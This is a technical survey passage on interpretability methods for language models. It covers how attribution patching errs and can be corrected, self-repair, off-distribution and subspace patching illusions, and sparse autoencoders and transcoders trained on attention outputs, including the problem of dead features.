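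Applied to one head at a time, this method converges on the exact patching effect, but it is slow. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. A faster version, EAP-IG, moves all parts of the model from one prompt's values to the other's together, so the number of backward passes doesn't grow with the number of heads. However, each score then includes interactions with everything else that moved, so it doesn't isolate the effect of patching one head. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use five steps and report that EAP-IG finds circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well, even though its scores don't closely match those from activation patching. EAP-IG is therefore better suited to finding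 candidate circuits than to measuring one head's effect.

Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H\, \delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. The full matrix would be enormous, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes one more backward pass. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and apply the formula at each. The sigmoid example shows why the steps matter:

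| Method | Gradient passes | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.030 |
| Hessian correction, one step | 2 | −0.206 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 5 | −1.005 |
| Hessian correction, five steps | 10 | −0.991 |
| Exact patching | 0 | −0.995 |

A single step improves the estimate but still misses most of the effect, because the curvature at 6 gives little indication of the steep part in the middle.

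According to Zhang and Wang, the main source of error in real models is the curvature of the whole network downstream of the patch. For MLP neurons, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

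They also use the second term as a warning sign. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a) \cdot \delta|}$$

In the sigmoid example, the correction is about six times as large as the estimate, so the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The score is therefore useful for deciding which estimates to recheck, but not which to reject.

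The next table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

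The largest error reduction at the 8-billion-parameter scale was 82%, for Llama-3.1-8B on indirect object identification (IOI). The same model's error barely changed on factual recall, where the researchers replaced a token with a random one rather than swapping names as they did for IOI. In Pythia-410M, the patch was too large for the one-step correction, which more than doubled the error.

Head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small, at the start of the middle layers, is one of those that attribution patching misranks. Wang and colleagues class it as a previous token head, but Zhang and Wang label it a duplicate token head. Exact patching gives it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a search that kept only the top 20 would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability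 score is 1.32, well above the threshold.

### Changing the gradient or measuring some effects exactly

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still uses a single backward pass, which takes little compute, but treats some quantities as constants during that pass. For example, GeLU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, and RelP holds this factor at its current value. It does the same with the scale used in layer normalisation, so both operations behave like linear ones.

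On 100 IOI prompts, RelP's scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The results for attention outputs were less consistent. Using RelP instead of attribution patching raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.965 in GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.395 to 0.569 in Qwen2-7B, and lowered it from 0.979 to 0.962 in GPT-2 Small. The case for RelP is therefore much stronger for MLP layers than for attention heads.

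Another option is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates for many parts err in the same direction on a given prompt. They patch a small sample exactly, take the median error and add it to every unchecked estimate. They use the remaining exact patches on the parts with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the parts with the largest estimates.

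Correcting for each attention head's typical error, learned from earlier prompts, cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI. The researchers suggest selection bias as the likely explanation, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

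In a small model like GPT-2 Small, patching every head exactly takes little compute, so there is little reason to estimate the scores. In larger models, researchers usually check the highest-ranked parts with exact patches. This check removes parts that only look important, but it misses important heads that the estimate ranked too low.

### Self-repair

Even an exact patch measures a head's effect only after the rest of the model has responded to the change. If later parts compensate, the head looks less important than it was in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that it made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda expect an effect of that size to be visible in most sweeps, but the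 remaining effect can be much smaller, as it is for the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

Backup heads are only one cause of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that attention heads are self-repaired across several models and on ordinary training text, so the effect isn't limited to tasks like IOI. They describe two other mechanisms. One is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. If removing a head shrinks the stream's scale by 5%, the rescaling makes everything left in it grow by about 5%. The other, which they call anti-erasure, involves a small number of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and have less to cancel when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda measured only the repair of direct effects on the logits, and caution that self-repair may work differently for heads that act through other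 heads.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found self-repair inside a single attention head. In their example, a head gives half its attention to each of two positions with value 1 and almost none to a third position with value 0, so its output is 1. Removing the attention score of either of the first two positions moves all the attention to the other, and the output stays at 1. The output drops to 0 only when both scores are removed.

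Gradients have the same blind spot. Using $A_j$ for the attention weight on position $j$, $s_j$ for its score and $g_j$ for the gradient of the measure with respect to $A_j$, Edin and colleagues derive:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the positions that receive much attention contribute equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero and the gradient is close to zero, even though the positions matter together. The scores measured for the earlier components that produced those queries and keys are then too low.

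Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights and found some in every input, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on cut-offs they chose for convenience. In their more informative direct test, on Llama-3.2-1B, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

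Their remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), spreads the attention more evenly during the backward pass, so the gradient behaves more as if several scores had changed together. It also holds the scale in layer normalisation constant and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, GIM had the best average result on one of the two measures and roughly matched EAP-IG on the other. But when Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of patching heads one at a time, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, which is unsurprising because GIM aims to estimate a joint effect.

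The low score correctly predicts what happens when someone removes the head, but it is misleading as an explanation of how the model normally produces its answer. To explain that, researchers have to look for self-repair in other ways. Path patching can hold the later heads fixed so that they can't compensate, which is how Wang and colleagues found the name movers. Denoising can reveal heads that are each sufficient alone. Ablating heads jointly shows whether their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, but even GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so researchers need some idea of which ones to test together.

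### Activations that never occur naturally

A patch can also change the answer by creating an unnatural internal state. One example is the split attention that Zhang and Nanda observed after adding random noise. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is much more general.

Patching a single coordinate can move an activation outside a circle of radius 1 even if the model's own activations never leave it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. If researchers try enough pairs, the same thing happens with any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. Similarly, patching a whole head inserts a value that the head produced on another prompt, but the model may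 never combine that value with the other heads' current outputs.

Grant and colleagues then examined three common interventions on real models: adding the average difference between two classes of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces. All three produced activations that differed measurably from the natural ones.

This need not invalidate a result. A change is harmless if later layers ignore it. For instance, if they use only the sign of some number, replacing 3.0 with 0.2 makes no difference, even if 0.2 never naturally occurs alongside the rest of the activation. A change is harmful ("pernicious", in the paper) if it activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs. The researchers built a tiny network to show how. It has three hidden units, and it assigns an input to class A if their outputs add up to more than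 zero. They then added the average difference between A and B to two activations from class B:

| Activation | Values | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, first case | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
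| Patched B, second case | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class from B to A. But the first works only through the third hidden unit, which is never active on natural inputs. Someone who checked only the output would conclude that this patch had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising A.

The damage can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first patch gives the expected answer in some contexts but in others pushes the network towards a third class that the context alone would not produce. Testing every context isn't feasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing a range of them and reporting how far the patched activations are from natural ones.

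They also tried to reduce the divergence by penalizing patched activations for being far from natural ones with the intended properties while learning which subspace to swap in a 7-billion-parameter model. A small penalty reduced the divergence, and the swaps worked as well as before. But a hidden pathway may still be active even when patched activations stay close to natural ones. The evidence for harmful divergence comes from small constructed networks, so how often it distorts results in real language models remains unknown.

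### Patching one direction

A head may carry several signals, so researchers often patch only one direction, or a subspace spanned by several, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't use the patched direction to carry the signal.

Their construction combines two directions. One is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the concept but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant, meaning that later layers respond to it but it doesn't vary between inputs. In a two-number version, the first number is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, and has no effect on the output. The second number controls the output but is 0 on both prompts. The patch copies the clean activation's component along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ into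 the corrupted activation:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{corr}} + \left(v \cdot x_{\text{clean}} - v \cdot x_{\text{corr}}\right) v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\, v = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. Patching either number alone would have no effect, since later layers ignore the first and the second is the same on both prompts. The diagonal patch uses the difference in the first, disconnected direction to change the activation along the second, dormant one.

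Researchers can check for this illusion by removing the part of the patched direction that later layers ignore and patching with what remains. In the example, only the second number remains, and the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in real models, on IOI and factual recall, but they identified one direction for IOI that they judged genuine.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this interpretation in a reply. They showed that explanations that seem intuitively correct can also meet the definition of an illusion, so the check may reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the illusions in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Both sides accept that the construction is possible, but they disagree about what a failed check proves. Grant and colleagues note that any change along a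 truly dormant direction is off-distribution by definition, so researchers can also compare the patched value along that direction with the values that occur on ordinary inputs.

The risk depends on what researchers patch. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the layer's neuron activity have no effect on the stream. A head's $z$ has only 64 dimensions, and its output matrix can pass all of them to the stream, although later layers may still ignore some. Patching all of $z$ avoids this illusion because it doesn't involve choosing a direction within $z$.

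### Which errors affect mid-layer heads

In GPT-2 Small, a mid-layer head in layer 6 is followed by six MLP layers and five attention layers, whereas a head in layer 11 is followed by only one MLP layer and the final normalisation. Each extra nonlinear layer can add error to a gradient estimate, and more later components can compensate for a missing head (self-repair). This suggests that gradient errors and self-repair are the most likely problems for mid-layer heads, but the measurements support only part of this argument.

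For gradient errors, Zhang and Wang found a peak in the middle of one model, Pythia-410M. Among its influential heads on IOI, the reliability score was highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24, where that task's circuit also lies. The peak may therefore reflect the task as much as the depth.

How quickly the curvature changes along a patch limits how well the correction can work. In GPT-2 Small, the median rate of change fell from 0.065 in layer 0 to between 0.001 and 0.002 in the middle layers, and to 0.0001 in layer 11. By this measure, patching scores for mid-layer heads are harder to correct than those for late heads but much easier than those for the earliest. Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend with depth.

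For self-repair, the argument from depth is an inference, because Rushing and Nanda's evidence concerns direct effects on the logits, while mid-layer heads such as the S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing what later heads attend to. This indirect effect passes through the later heads' softmax, where saturation and the compensation described by Edin and colleagues can both occur, but neither result shows how much they distort the scores of S-inhibition heads.

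Gradient approximations and backup heads both tend to hide important heads, so a low score for a mid-layer head is weak evidence that the head doesn't matter. If the score came from a gradient, researchers can check it with an exact patch. If the exact score is also low, the head may still have a backup, and researchers can ablate it together with other heads that attend to the same positions or write similar outputs.

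## Training a sparse autoencoder on neurons or attention outputs

Activation patching can show that a head matters for a behaviour, but most heads have several roles, and a patching score doesn't show what the head's output represents on a given prompt. To find out, researchers usually break the output into features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They run the trained language model on a large amount of text, save one kind of activation at every token, and train the SAE to reconstruct each activation using only a few of its many features. The language model's weights stay fixed.

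### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder of an SAE calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder adds the features back together:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e\,(x - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f + b_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $W_e$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each feature's value $f_i$ is either zero (off) or positive (active). Column $i$ of $W_d$ is feature $i$'s direction $d_i$, so the output $\hat{x}$ is $b_d$ plus the sum of $f_i d_i$ over the active features.

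The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so countless combinations of features could rebuild the same activation. To favour combinations with few active features, the classic loss adds a penalty to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a larger reconstruction error. Researchers fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer, without reducing the number of active features.

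Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, and in practice no known algorithm can do it at this scale. An SAE approximates it with a single encoder step. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, saw this limitation as an advantage because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model cannot read, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

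### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty in the loss above increases with how active a feature is, so it also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. Suppose a single feature should have an activation of 3.0. The loss is then $(3.0 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 3.0 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE learns 2.8 and consistently underestimates the feature.

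TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. They keep the $k$ highest encoder values at each token and set the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active features directly. But every token gets the same number, even though some need more features than others. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch instead, so the number can vary from token to token.

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and set any value below it to zero. The number of active features can therefore vary between tokens. The original version penalises the number of active features instead of their total activation, which avoids underestimating the activations.

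The next table applies the three rules to the same made-up encoder values. TopK uses $k = 2$, and the JumpReLU thresholds are 1.5 for feature B and 0.5 for the others.

| Feature | Encoder value | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Splitting polysemantic neurons

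Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs of different sizes on 8 billion activations of the MLP layer and mostly analyzed one with 4,096 features.

One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature. The neuron whose activity correlates most with the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons.

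To check whether such features were typical, one of the researchers scored a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each one's activity, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at the examples that activate them most strongly. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

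The number of features an SAE finds depends on its size. In an SAE with 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In an SAE with 4,096 features, they found three: one mainly for letters in base64, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. They suspect that larger SAEs divide the same concepts into narrower features, and that getting the number exactly right therefore isn't essential. Separate tests are needed to tell whether the features are the model's own or partly a product of the SAE.

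An alternative is to train a language model whose neurons each have one meaning from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even forcing the model to use one neuron at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so ordinary language-model training favors the polysemantic neuron.

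### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder trained on MLP activations shows which features are present but not how the layer computed them. A feature after the layer may depend on a feature before it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers can trace that dependence on one prompt, but it may differ on another. For example, if a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, it may not do so on others, and English surnames may activate the later feature too.

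A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the layer. Its equation is almost the same as an SAE's:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}\right) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

But $x$ is now the input of the MLP layer, and the loss compares the result with the layer's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Researchers can then use the transcoder in place of the layer. If feature $i$ is in one transcoder and feature $j$ is in a later one, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is $f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of $j$. The dot product, which describes the connection between the two features, is fixed after training, so only $f_i$ depends on the prompt.

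In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) compared 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE in the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's to be interpretable, which is too small a difference to favour either. However, 16 of the interpretable SAE features fired on a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's. At a given sparsity, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This last comparison is slightly biased towards transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for them.

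A transcoder handles each token position separately, as an MLP layer does, so it can't replace an attention layer, which combines information from several positions. Lorsa is a sparse replacement for attention layers. An ordinary SAE is simpler, but it decomposes only the layer's output and doesn't explain the attention pattern.

### Where to train an SAE for attention

Researchers can train an attention SAE on the $z$ vectors of all the heads in a layer, on the layer's final output, or on a single head's $z$. They can also train one on the residual stream after the layer. Each choice loses something:

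| Training site | Dimensions in GPT-2 Small | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $z$ vectors in a layer, joined end to end | 768 | A separate part of each feature for each head | Features spread over several layers |
| The layer's final output | 768 | What the layer adds to the stream | The separate part for each head |
| One head's $z$ | 64 | A simple link to that head | Features spread over several heads |
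| The residual stream | 768 | Everything still in the stream from earlier layers | Which layer or head wrote it |

Kissane and colleagues joined the 12 $z$ vectors of a GPT-2 Small layer into one vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. They trained one SAE on this vector instead of one per head because some features may be combinations of several heads' outputs. A feature direction in the joined vector has 12 pieces, one per head, and the lengths of the pieces roughly indicate which heads write the feature.

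The layer's final output is $W_O$ times the joined vector. Since this step is linear, Kissane and colleagues expected an SAE on the final output to find the same features. But the final output sums all the heads' contributions, so researchers can no longer tell from a feature's direction alone which heads it comes from. The features may also differ in practice. An SAE on $z$ is trained to reconstruct every direction in $z$, including any that $W_O$ almost erases, but those directions have little effect on the training loss of an SAE on the final output.

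Researchers most often train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream when they want to know what the model represents at a given point in the network. The residual stream is less useful for studying a mid-layer head, because a feature in the stream after layer 7 may come from a head in that layer or may have been there since layer 2.

### Measuring sparsity and error

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. If an SAE has 24,576 features and an L0 of 20, a typical token activates fewer than one feature in a thousand.

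Researchers often report the reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the fraction of variance missed by a set of publicly released SAEs, including four for layer 6 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. A perfect SAE would score 0. An SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 38 scored 0.23, and one with about 64,000 features and an L0 of 118 scored 0.12. Having more features, and more of them active, reduces the error, but the better SAE still misses about an eighth of the variance.

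The missing part may or may not matter to the model. To find out, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. The usual score is the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the right token. Suppose the loss is 3.20 for the intact model, 3.70 with the attention layer's output set to zero, and 3.32 with the SAE's reconstruction in its place. The SAE then recovers 1 − 0.12 / 0.50 = 76% of the loss.

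The score depends heavily on the ablation used for comparison. Replacing the layer's output with its mean usually does less harm than setting it to zero, and zeroing the whole residual stream does far more. In the next table, the SAE always raises the loss by the same 0.12, and the ablated losses are made up:

| Comparison | Loss when ablated | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer set to its mean | 3.40 | 40% |
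| Attention layer set to zero | 3.70 | 76% |
| Residual stream set to zero | 10.00 | 98% |

A harsher ablation makes the SAE look better. This also makes scores from different places in a model hard to compare, since an SAE on the residual stream gets a high score almost automatically. Kissane and colleagues used zero ablation to match the earlier work of Bricken and colleagues, whose main SAE recovered 79%. They recommend also reporting the raw losses, here 3.20 and 3.32.

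### Attention SAEs in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer of GPT-2 Small. Each had 24,576 features, except those for layers 5 and 7, which had twice as many. To judge how interpretable the features were, two of the researchers looked at 30 random features per layer. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all of its 20 strongest examples and in a sample of weaker ones.

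| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable features | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
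| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |

In the middle layers, 4 to 9, the SAEs recovered 76% to 88% of the loss, and 60% to 97% of the sampled features were interpretable. Layer 8 scored lowest of all 12 layers on both measures. This makes IOI harder to study, because two of the four S-inhibition heads are in layer 8.

With only 30 features per layer, most of the differences could be due to chance. Layer 8's confidence interval overlaps those of layers 5, 6, 7 and 9, but not layer 4's. The researchers acknowledge that their judgements are subjective and that they may have missed abstract patterns, especially in the middle layers. An SAE for layer 6 of the larger Gemma-2B had similar scores, with 75% of the loss recovered and 66% of features interpretable, but it needed an L0 of 90.

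Many of the interpretable features involved information from earlier in the text. Some were induction features, such as one in a two-layer model that fired on "black" when "blackboard" had appeared earlier and predicted "board". Others tracked the immediate context, such as being inside a question, or the general topic, such as pets.

The percentages cover only live features. Kissane and colleagues excluded any feature that didn't activate at least once in 100,000 inputs.

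### Why attention SAEs have so many dead features

A dead feature is one that never activates. It contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and it usually can't recover by itself, because the encoder weights of an inactive feature receive no gradient. Counts from different papers aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the number of examples checked. Bricken and colleagues checked 100 million examples and found 168 dead features out of 4,096.

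Attention outputs produce more dead features than most other activations do. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link this to the number of dimensions that the outputs really use. They collected 10 million activations from each of several places in a model, mainly layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. They subtracted the mean and calculated the singular values $\sigma_k$, which describe how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these they computed the effective rank:

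$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

The effective rank is 2 if two directions vary equally, but 1.38 if one accounts for 90% of the total and the other for 10%.

In layer 15, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,520, or 62% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Keeping the top 39% of directions in the attention output was enough to recover 99% of the loss, while the MLP output and the residual stream needed over 95%. In a middle layer of GPT-2, the effective rank out of 768 dimensions was 515 for attention outputs, 703 for MLP outputs, and 656 for the residual stream.

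Part of the reason is the output matrix $W_O$, which shrinks some directions of the joined $z$ vectors much more than others. The researchers suggest that heads in the same layer write to overlapping directions, so together they cover fewer dimensions than they could.

Attention outputs didn't always have the lowest effective rank. On code, Qwen3-8B's attention outputs had an effective rank of 2,410, compared with 2,000 for its residual stream. The difference between attention outputs and MLP outputs is more consistent than the difference between attention outputs and the residual stream.

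Wang, Ge and colleagues then trained TopK SAEs on attention outputs and on the residual stream in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated over 10 million tokens. These are the shares of dead features in SAEs with 32,768 features:

| Layer | Training site | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Attention output | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
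| 7 | Residual stream | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15 | Attention output | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| 15 | Residual stream | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23 | Attention output | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23 | Residual stream | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Making the SAE larger is an inefficient way to get more live features. In layer 15, with an L0 of 32, quadrupling the size from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of dead features from 69% to 87%, so the number of live features rose only from about 5,100 to 8,400.

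Low rank probably doesn't fully explain dead features. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank in all three layers (between 3,611 and 3,664), yet at an L0 of 32 the share of dead features ranges from 0.3% to 45.7%. The researchers report a strong correlation between rank and dead features but say its cause is unresolved.

The table also shows that a higher L0 leaves fewer features dead and lowers the reconstruction error. But it also gives people more active features to interpret on each token, and the rarer ones may be less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features in TopK SAEs for GPT-2's residual stream stay active when a text is paraphrased. When $k$ was raised from 32 to 128, the average chance that a rare feature would stay active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Rare features often barely make the top $k$, so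 a small change in wording can push them out. Changing the size of the SAE had little effect. The paper didn't test attention outputs.

### Starting features in the right directions

Researchers revive dead features during training in several ways. Resampling, which Bricken and colleagues introduced and Kissane and colleagues also used, periodically resets dead features to match activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly. AuxK adds a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error.

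Wang, Ge and colleagues instead try to prevent features from dying. Their method, Active Subspace Initialization, finds the directions along which the activations vary most (768 in most experiments). Before training, it projects each feature's random direction onto the space those directions span. It also sets each feature's encoder vector to match its decoder direction.

These are the results for attention outputs in layer 15, using 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, averaged over three runs:

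| Training method | Dead features | Normalised squared error | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| AuxK | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

The method almost eliminates dead features but only slightly improves the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. A blinded comparison of features learned with and without the method found no significant difference in interpretability. The main benefit is therefore more usable features for the same compute.

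All three SAEs leave about a third of the squared error yet raise the model's loss by less than 0.01. A small increase in loss therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has captured most of the activation. The part it misses may be unimportant, or it may matter only for behaviours that are rare in ordinary text, so a circuit built from features also has to account for the error.

For an SAE with about a million features, the initialisation alone left more dead features than AuxK did, although reconstruction was still better. The share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1% only after the researchers also switched to SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a feature's weights only when the feature is active. In layer 7, where the effective rank is lower, 5,308 of 32,768 features still died. The method also does little if training starts with a high L0 and gradually reduces it, because the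 features drift out of the chosen space early on.

### Activations with a large constant offset

Features can also die because the activations are far from zero on average. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder value of feature $i$, whose encoder vector is $w_i$, into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

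$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. If a feature has a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate, the coordinate adds −10 to its pre-activation, which the others can rarely offset, so the feature almost never fires. With a weight of +0.01, the coordinate adds +10 and the feature fires on nearly every input. In a TopK SAE, a feature that is always active also takes up one of the $k$ places, leaving fewer for other features.

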